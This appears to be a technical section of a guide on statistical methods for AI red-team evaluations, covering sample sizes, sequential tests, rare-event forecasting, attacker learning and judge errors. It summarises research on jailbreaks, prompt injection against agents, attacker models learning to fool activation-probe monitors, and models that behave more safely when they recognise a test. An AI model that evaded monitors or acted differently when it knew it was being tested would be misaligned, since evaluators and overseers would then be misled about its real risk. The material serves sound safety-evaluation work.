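### Running each prompt more than once

If evaluators run each prompt m times, the size of a zero-failure plan depends on q, the chance that a randomly drawn prompt produces no success in any of its m runs. Because the prompts are independent, the plan requires ln(0.05) / ln(q) of them.

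To calculate q, the evaluator must assume how success rates vary between prompts. The following calculation uses ten runs per prompt and assumes a beta distribution with an average rate of 0.1% and an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3.

1. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. They add up to (1 − ρ)/ρ, or 2.333, and a is 0.1% of that sum. So a = 0.00233 and b = 2.331.
2. The chance that all m runs of a prompt fail is q = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1). This is equivalent to a formula that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.
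3. The first factor is 0.9990 and the tenth is 0.9998. A prompt that has already failed nine times is probably a weak one, so its tenth run is much less likely to succeed than its first.
4. The product of the ten factors is 0.995684, and ln(0.05) / ln(0.995684) = 692.6. The evaluator therefore needs 693 prompts, or 6,930 runs.

The next table repeats the calculation for other intraclass correlations.

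| Intraclass correlation | Prompts | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 429 | 4,290 |
| 0.3 | 693 | 6,930 |
| 0.7 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 2,995 | 29,950 |

At a correlation of 0.3, repeating prompts requires 2.3 times as many runs as using a new prompt for each run, but less than a quarter as many prompts. This saves money if writing a prompt costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a run. The usual design effect of 3.7 would give about 11,080 runs, which is too many because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while a zero-failure plan depends only on whether each prompt succeeds at least once.

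This design depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from a campaign without successes, so the evaluator has to take it from another model or an easier category of attacks. The number of prompts needed also depends on how success rates are distributed across prompts. If 0.33% of prompts succeed about 30% of the time and the rest never do, the average and the intraclass correlation are the same as in the example, but the plan needs 926 prompts. Running 2,995 different prompts once each avoids both assumptions.

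### Waiting for a fixed number of successes

A zero-failure plan can only give an upper bound. To estimate a rare rate, the evaluator can keep running new prompts until a fixed number of successes, r, has occurred. According to Mendo's *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2010), J. B. S. Haldane first discussed this method, called inverse binomial sampling, in 1945.

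If the campaign stops at the r-th success, after N runs, Haldane's unbiased estimate of the success rate is (r − 1)/(N − 1). Dividing r by N would overestimate the rate, by about 7% on average for r = 16, because the campaign always ends on a success. The relative standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√r, or 25% for r = 16. When successes are rare, 1/√(r − 2) is more accurate and gives 27%.

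Neither formula contains the success rate, so the evaluator can fix the relative precision without guessing the rate, which no fixed sample size allows. The number of runs remains uncertain. It is r/p on average, so 16 successes take about 1,600 runs at a rate of 1%, 16,000 at 0.1% and 160,000 at 0.01%. Even if the evaluator knew that the rate was 0.1%, the campaign could easily take as few as 9,100 runs or as many as 24,700.

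For rare successes and r = 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from approximately 9.1/N to 24.7/N. If the 16th success comes on run 14,500, the estimate is 0.103% and the interval is 0.063% to 0.171%. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) studies intervals of this kind, whose ends are fixed multiples of the estimate and whose confidence level holds whatever the true rate is. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes the approach as reliable in practice for estimating rare-event probabilities.

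Evaluators who want a mathematical guarantee instead of an approximation can use a theorem in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019). It gives a number of successes that keeps the relative error below a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence, at every possible success rate. For an error below 50% with 95% confidence, the theorem requires 52 successes, or about 52,000 runs at a rate of 0.1%. This is very cautious, since at rates this low 16 successes already achieve the same precision about 95% of the time.

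Event-driven clinical trials work on the same principle. A red team can use it to compare two systems with rare successes by giving both equal numbers of runs and stopping once their successes add up to a planned total. If the systems are equally safe, each success is equally likely to come from either one. If one system has half the success rate of the other, two thirds of the successes should come from the less safe system. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 68 successes in total, or about 45,000 runs per system if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

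As before, running each prompt only once is safest, because repeated successes from a few vulnerable prompts add little precision. The campaign also needs a maximum number of runs in case the success rate is extremely low. If it reaches that limit with too few successes for an estimate, the evaluator can report an exact upper bound on the rate instead. For example, three successes in 30,000 runs would support a bound of 0.026%.

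### Wald's sequential test

Sometimes the evaluator only has to decide whether a system is acceptable. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for industrial quality control during the Second World War, compares two rates chosen in advance. Suppose a rate of 0.05% is acceptable, a rate of 0.2% is not, and the evaluator wants at most about a 5% chance of error in either direction. After k successes in n runs, the likelihood ratio is

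(0.002/0.0005)ᵏ × (0.998/0.9995)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are at the higher success rate than at the lower one. Each success multiplies the ratio by 4, and each run without a success reduces it by 0.15%. The test accepts the higher rate when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and the lower rate when it falls to 1/19.

If no run succeeds, the test accepts the lower rate, 0.05%, after 1,961 runs. Each success delays this by 924 runs. Three successes in the first 811 runs are enough to accept the higher rate, 0.2%. On average, the test takes about 3,400 runs if the lower rate is true and 2,400 if the higher rate is true. A fixed-size test that keeps both error rates below 5% needs about 5,920 runs.

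Accepting the lower rate does not prove that the true rate is 0.05% or less, because the 95% upper bound after 1,961 runs without a success is still 0.15%. The test's error limits also don't apply to true rates between the two it compares. If the true rate were 0.1%, twice the acceptable rate, the test would still accept the lower rate about 62% of the time. A developer who wants to publish an upper bound should use a zero-failure plan, while Wald's test suits internal decisions such as whether to run more expensive tests on a new version.

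### What a clean result can prove

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Bandana Kaur uses the same likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result (one with no successes) should change anyone's mind. For an unacceptable rate u and an acceptable rate v, the ratio after n independent clean runs is

[(1 − u)/(1 − v)]ⁿ

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is near 1, the result provides almost no evidence. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result can shift the odds within a given budget.

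Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench. When comparing a success rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, seeing no successes gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. That would only lower someone's confidence that the system is unsafe from 50% to 44%. One success would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise it from 50% to 61%.

The same benchmark is much more informative about common failures. In deciding whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, seeing no successes lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 7%. Even one success lowers it to 13%, because a system with a 1% rate should have produced about five. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless.

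For a fixed number of runs, the formula gives the failure rate below which a clean result is no longer useful. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate u, halving the odds that the system has the unacceptable rate takes about 1.39/u clean runs. With a budget of 100,000 runs, this is possible only if u is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

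The exact boundary depends on how much evidence the decision requires, which Kaur derives from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, a clean result has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. This takes 9,204 runs at an unacceptable rate of 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 runs, the lowest unacceptable rate that can be ruled out to this standard is about 9 in 100,000.

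A better attack can provide the same evidence with far less testing. Kaur considers an adaptive campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as after 4,400 clean runs of ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. If a campaign would break unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 85% of the time, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Judging the evidence from a failed campaign therefore requires its success rates against both safe and unsafe systems.

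These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real campaign is difficult. If an evaluator repeats a campaign ten times against a model known to be dangerous and succeeds every time, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the campaign works at least 74% of the time. At 74%, a failed campaign reduces the odds by a factor of 3.5 instead of nine. Kaur also warns that a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt in response to the last.

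### Testing Kaur's independence assumption

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten similar requests, and success rates vary across families according to a beta distribution, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3. If no prompt succeeds, the likelihood ratio for a 1% success rate against a 0.5% rate is 0.32, compared with 0.07 if the prompts were independent. The probability that the system is unsafe then falls from 50% to 24%, rather than to 7%.

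If the 100,000 runs consist of 10,000 prompts run ten times each, with the same correlation, the boundary also moves, from 1.4 to about 3.2 in 100,000. Kaur acknowledges that clustering weakens clean results and recommends a beta-binomial model, which is the model used here. The qualitative conclusion still holds because the boundary only roughly doubles.

Kaur's example of unclear reporting comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Out of 328 prompts, four led to a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a rate per prompt of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

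A different kind of dependence would do more to weaken the evidence from clean results. If there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model behaves safely throughout any test, perhaps because it can distinguish tests from real use, then a clean result has at least a 10% probability even if the model is unsafe. No number of clean runs can then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten, and new prompts do not help if the model recognises them as tests too. Kaur mentions this possibility and expects it to make the limit on clean results stricter.

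A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries reflect ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers.

### Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000

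Some methods use the results of a small campaign to predict the results of a larger one. SABER, a method from Feng and colleagues, predicts the share of harmful requests that an attacker could get answered with up to N attempts at each request. It works in three steps.

1. The evaluator attacks every request n times, for example 100, and counts the successes.
2. The software fits a beta distribution to the success rates of the requests.
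3. It predicts the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts as 1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/N)ᵃ, where Sₙ is the observed share after n attempts and a is the first parameter of the beta distribution.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the predicted share within 1,000 attempts is 84%. A small a means that many requests have very low success rates, so the share rises slowly with more attempts.

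Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. After 100 attempts per request, its predictions for 1,000 attempts were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simple baseline was wrong by 12.04 points, largely because it predicts that a request with no successes so far will never succeed.

In the latest version of the paper, posted on 8 February 2026, the abstract and the main table give this result as 1.66, but the introduction gives 1.25. The twelve individual errors in the table average 1.66, so that is the figure to use. Feng and colleagues have also released SABER as a Python package.

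The predictions can change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds specially generated text to the prompt succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that randomly alters letters, but the letter-altering attack had the higher success rate by 15 attempts.

However, successes were not rare in these tests. In all twelve combinations, at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, and 100 attempts per request produced plenty of data for fitting the distribution. If no attack succeeds in the small campaign, the best-fitting value of a approaches zero, and SABER predicts that no attack will ever succeed. An interim variance estimate of zero fails in the same way.

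### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate the probability p, however small, that each prompt produces the dangerous behaviour, and use the ten highest values to predict the highest in the larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for the most dangerous prompts should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

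For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% succeed in at least one in a million runs, and the top 0.1% in at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, where p is the probability of success per run. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 should succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous among 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

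Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, mostly requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

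The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues caution that the forecasts depend on only ten prompts, so they are sensitive to which prompts are in the evaluation.

Most of these experiments also calculated the probability of a particular output or keyword directly from the model's token probabilities. An evaluator who sees only the final responses would need thousands of runs per prompt to measure probabilities this small.

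### When a fitted tail misleads

All of these forecasts assume that the observed pattern continues at larger numbers of attempts. SABER's beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. If half of the requests succeed within 100 attempts and a filter always blocks the other half, SABER with a = 0.3 will predict that 75% succeed within 1,000 attempts, although the true share will stay at 50%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable requests. With only 100 attempts, though, a request that never succeeds looks almost the same as one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

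Underestimating success is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared forecasts with the results of 10,000 runs per problem on harmful requests, mathematics and programming. An earlier method that fitted a distribution consistently underestimated success over many attempts. A beta-binomial fit was more accurate when the evaluator also distributed the runs adaptively, instead of giving each problem the same number.

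A new attack can change the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that prompt injection can change the growth in success from slow and polynomial to exponential. If 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, SABER's curve with a = 0.4 leaves 16% unbroken after 1,000, while exponential decline at a constant rate leaves about 0.01%. Evaluators should therefore fit a separate curve for each attack method and check its predictions against runs left out of the fit.

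### Importance sampling

Another approach is to make rare outputs more common and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by changing its internal activations. They sample responses from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's rate of harmful responses to a given prompt as the average of

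(probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a success. With this weighting, the estimate equals the original model's true rate on average. Very uneven weights make the estimate unstable, so Angell and colleagues keep the unsafe version fairly close to the original, for example by letting the original model finish responses that the unsafe one started.

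The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 runs. The method is hard to check for much rarer outputs, because the comparison used 10,000 ordinary runs per prompt, which would produce only about one success at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any prompts that had no success in the ordinary runs.

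Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of harmful response. Suppose the original model produces two types, each once in 10,000 runs, and the unsafe version often produces one but almost never the other. After 500 runs, the estimate will probably be half the true rate, yet it will seem precise because the results look consistent. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often do not have.

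A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the success rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording raised the estimated success rate for a Llama model from about 1 in 10 million to 28%. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed per prompt, but the evaluator still needs many different prompts to estimate an average rate.

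*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that doesn't need an unsafe version. It generates many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies some and drops others, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if 2 out of 100 unfinished responses look risky, the algorithm might continue with a total of 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.04%, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 1.96%. The total weight of the harmful responses at the end is an unbiased estimate even if the grouping was poor, though poor grouping makes the estimate more variable. The best signals for grouping come from inside the model.

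An unbiased method can still return zero most of the time and a large overestimate occasionally. Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined this problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over input texts often found no examples and returned zero. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as six steps with a 10% chance each make up a one-in-a-million event. It was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. A method that tends to overestimate may therefore be the better choice when deciding whether to release a model, because an underestimate could hide a serious danger.

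## Attackers, models and scoring that change during the campaign

Every plan described so far assumes the same success rate in both stages. This is usually close to true in clinical trials, because patients do not learn from the treatment of earlier patients. In a red-team campaign, the success rate can change between stages because attackers learn from earlier attempts, or because the model or the scoring changes.

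### How much attackers learn

Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, measured how quickly language models improve as attackers. Their target, an activation probe, was a small classifier that flagged high-stakes conversations by reading a model's internal activations. In each round, the attacker wrote a batch of conversations meant to fool the probe. A judge model decided the correct labels, and the attacker saw the results with brief reasons before writing the next batch. The attackers received no extra training and learned only from this feedback.

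The table shows how often they fooled the probe in the first batch, before any feedback, and in the second half of the batches.

| Attacker | Missed high-stakes conversations, first batch | Second half | False alarms, first batch | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 21.6% |
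| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 7.3% |

The first-batch rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests batches of about 25 conversations. A rate of 20% in 25 conversations has a 95% interval from about 7% to 41%, so chance cannot explain GPT-5's rise to 88%. GPT-OSS-120B hardly improved at finding conversations the probe missed, so an evaluator cannot correct for learning by applying the same curve to every model. The probe had also performed well on ordinary test data, but that performance did not predict how often it would fail against an attacker with feedback.

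Some attackers also carry lessons from one task to the next. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model of the same name trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. In one test, the attacker had ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, and it could choose which to attack next and apply what it had learned on one task to the others. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 model made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

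An interim estimate of the attacker's success rate in such a campaign could be too low or too high. The attacker has less experience during the early tasks, which lowers the rate, but may also choose the easiest tasks first, which raises it.

Learning also makes the formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries unreliable. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once 33% of the time. If the chance rises steadily from 2% to 10% over those 20 attempts, they succeed at least once 71% of the time. Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern with an attacker that could test its drafts on the target model. For the same number of queries, refining one attack step by step succeeded more often than making independent attempts.

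### What a rising rate does to the recalculation

Suppose an evaluator wants a half-width of 1 percentage point and runs 400 prompts once each in the first stage. Eight succeed, or 2%, and the usual formula gives a total of 753 runs. By the second stage, the attackers have learned enough to succeed 10% of the time, so the remaining 353 runs produce about 35 successes.

The pooled rate is 43 out of 753, or 5.7%, with an ordinary interval from 4.1% to 7.4%. This interval is wider than planned and contains neither 2% nor 10%. The pooled rate is an average of these two stage rates, weighted by stage sizes that the evaluator chose. If the second stage had included 3,000 runs, the pooled rate would have been 9.1%.

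Another recalculation would not solve the problem. With a rate of 5.7%, the formula gives a total of about 2,070 runs, but the extra runs at the higher rate would raise the pooled rate to 8.4%. The pooled rate would keep changing as runs were added, so the final figure would depend mainly on when the campaign ended.

Comparing the stages can reveal such a change. Under the E20 draft published by FDA, sponsors should discuss with regulators beforehand whether the stages will be large enough to assess the effects of an adaptation, and should also discuss any unexpected difference between stages. In the example, the difference between 2% and 10% is far too large to be due to chance, so the evaluator should report both rates and drop the pooled one.

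Smaller changes are easy to miss. If the rate had only doubled, from 2% to 4%, a test comparing these two stages would have had about 36% power. A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the attackers stopped learning.

### Separating the search from the measurement

The most practical remedy is to let attackers learn freely first and measure their success rate afterwards.

1. During the search, people or models develop attacks against a set of practice requests. The evaluator saves every attempt but does not use these results to estimate the rate.
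2. The evaluator freezes the attacks, including the version of any attacker model and the notes it has accumulated.
3. The evaluator draws fresh requests that played no part in the search, and applies the frozen attacks to them.
4. The interim look and the recalculation use only the results from these fresh requests.

An attacker may adapt while working on a single request, as long as the evaluator resets the attacker's memory before the next one. Each observation is then the whole attempt at one request, and the first and second stages measure the same thing.

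Fresh data matter even if the attacks stop changing, because picking the attacks that did best in testing inflates their measured success rates. If a team tries 100 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%, the one that does best will have a measured success rate of 39% on average. Picking the most promising harm category also inflates its measured rate.

The evaluator also has to decide when to stop searching for attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, repeatedly trained models to generate attacks and tested them on the same development set after each round. Attack success rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. A red team could use a similar curve to decide when to freeze its attacks. Because that decision depends partly on the development results, the team could then measure the frozen attacks on a separate set.

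A frozen attack measures what attackers could do with the preparation they had done when it was frozen. It can also make a new model look safer than it is, because attacks developed on the old model may transfer poorly, and this may account for part of any improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defender models and found that attacks developed for one did not always work on the others.

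A fair comparison therefore gives each model its own search, with the same budget and starting information. Wallace and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-Red attack successive OpenAI models in an internal copy of a public prompt injection challenge. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each newer model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red does not.

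### Treating the whole campaign as one observation

Some evaluations measure how well an attacker learns, for example by counting how many of ten tasks the attacker can break within a week. Freezing the attacks would prevent the learning that the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator can instead repeat the campaign from scratch and count each campaign as one observation.

Results can differ considerably between campaigns because an early lucky discovery may shape the rest of the campaign. Blandfort and Graham warn of "substantial variation" between runs with the same configuration, and some of their results for particular scenarios come from a single run. Wallace and colleagues ran the ten-task test three times for each attacker, from independent starting points, and reported the average and range.

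Three campaigns are enough to show whether results vary, but not to estimate the typical result precisely. The range from the lowest to the highest of three independent results contains the true median 75% of the time, compared with 97% for six. Every campaign in Wallace and colleagues' test used the same ten tasks, so the range applies only to new campaigns on those tasks.

Stein's procedure works reasonably well at this level if the campaign scores are roughly normal. Suppose the success rates of five pilot campaigns have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the evaluator wants a half-width of 10 points. The multiplier for five observations is 2.776, so the required total is (2.776 × 15/10)² = 17.3, or 18 campaigns. This is expensive if people carry out the attacks, but may be affordable with automated attackers. The attackers have to start each campaign with no memory of the others,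 which is hard to arrange with the same human team.

### Recording attempts until the first success

An evaluator can also record how many attempts each request takes before an attack first succeeds. This count is meaningful even if the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next as attackers refine their approach.

The number of steps an attack needs reflects the attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a metric that discounts success according to that number. *MT-JailBench* (2026) tested five multi-turn attacks with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. The attacks differed substantially in how much they depended on a larger budget.

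Some requests will not succeed before the budget runs out. The number of attempts they need is then censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that it exceeds the limit. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they often handle it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies this estimator to AI agents by counting the attack strategies needed to produce the first harmful result.

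Suppose a red team tries 100 requests once and succeeds on 10. It has money for a second attempt on only 50 of the remaining 90, chosen at random, and succeeds on 10 of those. Dividing the 20 successes by all 100 requests would underestimate the success rate within two attempts, while dividing by the 60 requests that either succeeded the first time or were tried twice would overestimate it. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the proportions that failed at each attempt, 90% and 80%, to estimate that 72% of requests would fail both times. The estimated success rate within two attempts is therefore 28%.

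These shares can also show that attackers are learning. If the attackers were not improving, the success rate among the remaining requests would stay level or fall, apart from chance, because the easiest requests succeed first and drop out. Here it rose from 10% to 20%, which suggests that the attackers had improved.

If the team drops requests that seem hopeless, the remaining requests are easier than average and the estimate is too high. To avoid this bias, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) set the number of attempts for each prompt before seeing any responses. Their paper, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, gives a method for predicting how many responses a model can generate to a new prompt before the first unsafe one.

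1. A statistical model looks at each prompt and predicts a number of attempts that should pass safely.
2. On a separate set of prompts, the evaluator decides at random which ones to run that many times, with known probabilities.
3. If a prompt had a 25% chance of selection and produces an unsafe response too early, it counts as four failures, to represent similar prompts that the evaluator did not run.
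4. The evaluator adjusts the predictions until the estimated share of early failures is at most 10%.

The result is a lower bound that should hold for about 90% of new prompts, but the mathematical guarantee is weaker for moderate samples. With 1,000 prompts in the second step and no failure counting more than twice, Davidov and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the bound holds for about 70% of new prompts, at 95% confidence.

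Attempts at the same prompt may depend on each other in any way, so the attacker can learn while working on it, but the prompts themselves must be independent. An attacker that applies what it learned on one task to the next, as in the GPT-Red test, breaks this condition unless the evaluator resets the attacker between tasks.

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Shai Feldman and Yaniv Romano, 2026) extends this approach to attacks over several turns and allocates the budget dynamically. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, November 2026) applies the same kind of measurement to AI agents that receive a stream of tasks. Before each task, the method gives an upper bound on the number of interactions until success. It raises later bounds when the agent exceeds the current one and lowers them when the agent finishes in time. To save money, it follows only a random selection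 of unfinished tasks up to the bound and gives those results more weight.

In tests on programming, document retrieval and instruction following, the method came closer to its target coverage than a simpler calibrated method did, and its bounds were tighter. The bounds keep adjusting, so they can follow gradual changes in tasks and agents. But the coverage is an average over the whole stream, so the bounds could fail often in one period and rarely in another. Lotan and colleagues suggest using such bounds for unsafe behaviour too. A red team would usually want a lower bound, since the danger is that an attack succeeds sooner than expected.

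### Updates to the model or safeguard

The target can change as much as the attacker. In GPT-Red's training, where attackers and defenders learned together, the attack success rate dipped when a defender became resistant to the current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. If a developer patches a model during a campaign, an interim look taken during a similar dip would give a low rate that may not last.

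The simplest protection is to test a fixed version of the whole system, including its filters and instructions. If the developer has to release an urgent patch, the evaluator should end the current stage and start a new one. The old results still describe the old version, but pooling them with the new ones would give a rate that describes neither version.

In a comparison of two systems, patching only one changes the question being tested. If a patch affects both, a combination test still controls the Type I error, but a significant result means only that the systems differed in at least one stage, which could be the one before the patch.

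Evaluators who test a commercial service may not know when it changes, but they can check for changes by repeating a set of anchor prompts at the start and end of each stage. With 50 anchor prompts, ten runs of each, a success rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if the service has not been updated. The standard error would be 3.7 points if each round used new prompts. By repeating the same prompts, evaluators can therefore detect a change of about 4.4 points with 80% power.

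Some anchor prompts must succeed part of the time, because a set that always fails cannot show an improvement. The evaluator should also keep the anchor prompts secret from the developer, who might otherwise fix the responses to those prompts without making the system safer in general.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves more safely when it detects a test, its runs also depend on one another. Prompts that share an artificial company name or an unrealistic set of tools can reveal the test in the same way, so their runs succeed or fail together even if the requests are unrelated.

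Suppose an evaluator builds 20 simulated workplaces and runs 25 different prompts in each. The model recognises half of the workplaces as tests and resists every attack there, while attacks in the others succeed 10% of the time. The overall rate is 5%, and the intraclass correlation within workplaces is about 0.05. The design effect is therefore 2.3, so the 500 runs estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 220 independent runs would.

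The interim look is less reliable if it covers only a few workplaces. After 50 runs in two workplaces, the chance of seeing no successes is 29%, compared with 8% for independent runs. The evaluator should spread the first stage across as many workplaces as possible and treat each as a cluster.

Adjusting for clustering corrects the width of the interval but not the estimated rate. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the relevant rate is 10%, and more runs in the same workplaces will only narrow the interval around 5%. If all 500 prompts use one recognisable workplace, the results may look perfectly consistent. Only more realistic tests can reveal this problem. The evaluator can also separately report the runs in which the model mentions being tested, although a model may recognise a test without saying so.

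### Judge errors when successes are rare

At low success rates, the judge's false positives can easily outnumber the real successes. Suppose attacks succeed in 0.1% of runs, and the judge recognises every success but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outputs. In 10,000 runs, it flags about 10 real successes and 50 harmless outputs, so the observed success rate is about 0.6%.

The correction formula for judge errors returns the true rate if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly:

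(0.6% − 0.5%) / (100% − 0.5%) ≈ 0.1%

In practice, nobody knows the judge's 0.5% false positive rate exactly. If the judge flagged five of 1,000 outputs that people confirmed were harmless, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.16% to 1.16%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from below zero to 0.44%. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 harmless outputs.

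Even if the evaluator knew the false positive rate, false alarms would add enough noise that estimating the true rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 92,500 runs, compared with 15,350 without them. An interim recalculation based on the judge's flags would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes.

Having people review every apparent success takes much less work. In the example, they would read the transcripts of the 60 apparent successes among the 10,000 runs and keep the 10 real ones. A single misgraded transcript can change the result. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written prompt injections against GPT-5.6, the only apparent success was a grading error, so none of the attacks had worked.

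Zero-failure plans depend on such reviews. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the judge would flag about 15 outputs in 2,995 runs of a perfectly safe system, so the system would almost certainly fail without human review. False positives can also distort records of the first success by ending the attempts too soon. At the same false positive rate and a true success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the first apparent success would come after about 167 attempts on average instead of 1,000. A person should confirm each success before the script stops working on that request.

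Reviewing flagged outputs does not find successes that the judge missed. If there are ten successes and the judge flags only 80% of them, reviewers will confirm about eight and miss two. Reading 500 random unflagged transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of finding either one. Testing the judge on transcripts of known successes, for example from the search phase, is more efficient. If it flags 80 out of 100, the evaluator can divide the eight confirmed successes by 0.8 to estimate ten in total. This assumes that the known successes are as easy to recognise as the new ones. A more sensitive judge setting would miss fewer successes but flag more transcripts for people to read.

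Judge errors can also become more common as attackers learn. In Blandfort and Graham's experiment, the attacker received feedback based on the judge's labels, so it could improve by finding cases the judge mislabelled. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of the judge's labels, including one that treated trouble updating the mailing address for an investment account as high-stakes. They say some of the false alarms Gemma found could be the judge's errors. A false positive rate measured in the first stage may therefore be too low for the second.

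To keep the scoring consistent, the evaluator should save every transcript and score both stages at the end with the same version of the judge. Human reviewers' scoring can also drift as they tire or change their view of borderline cases. To check for this, the evaluator can mix some first-stage transcripts into the second stage, without identifying them, and see whether the reviewers still give them the same scores.

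## Writing the protocol and checking a finished campaign

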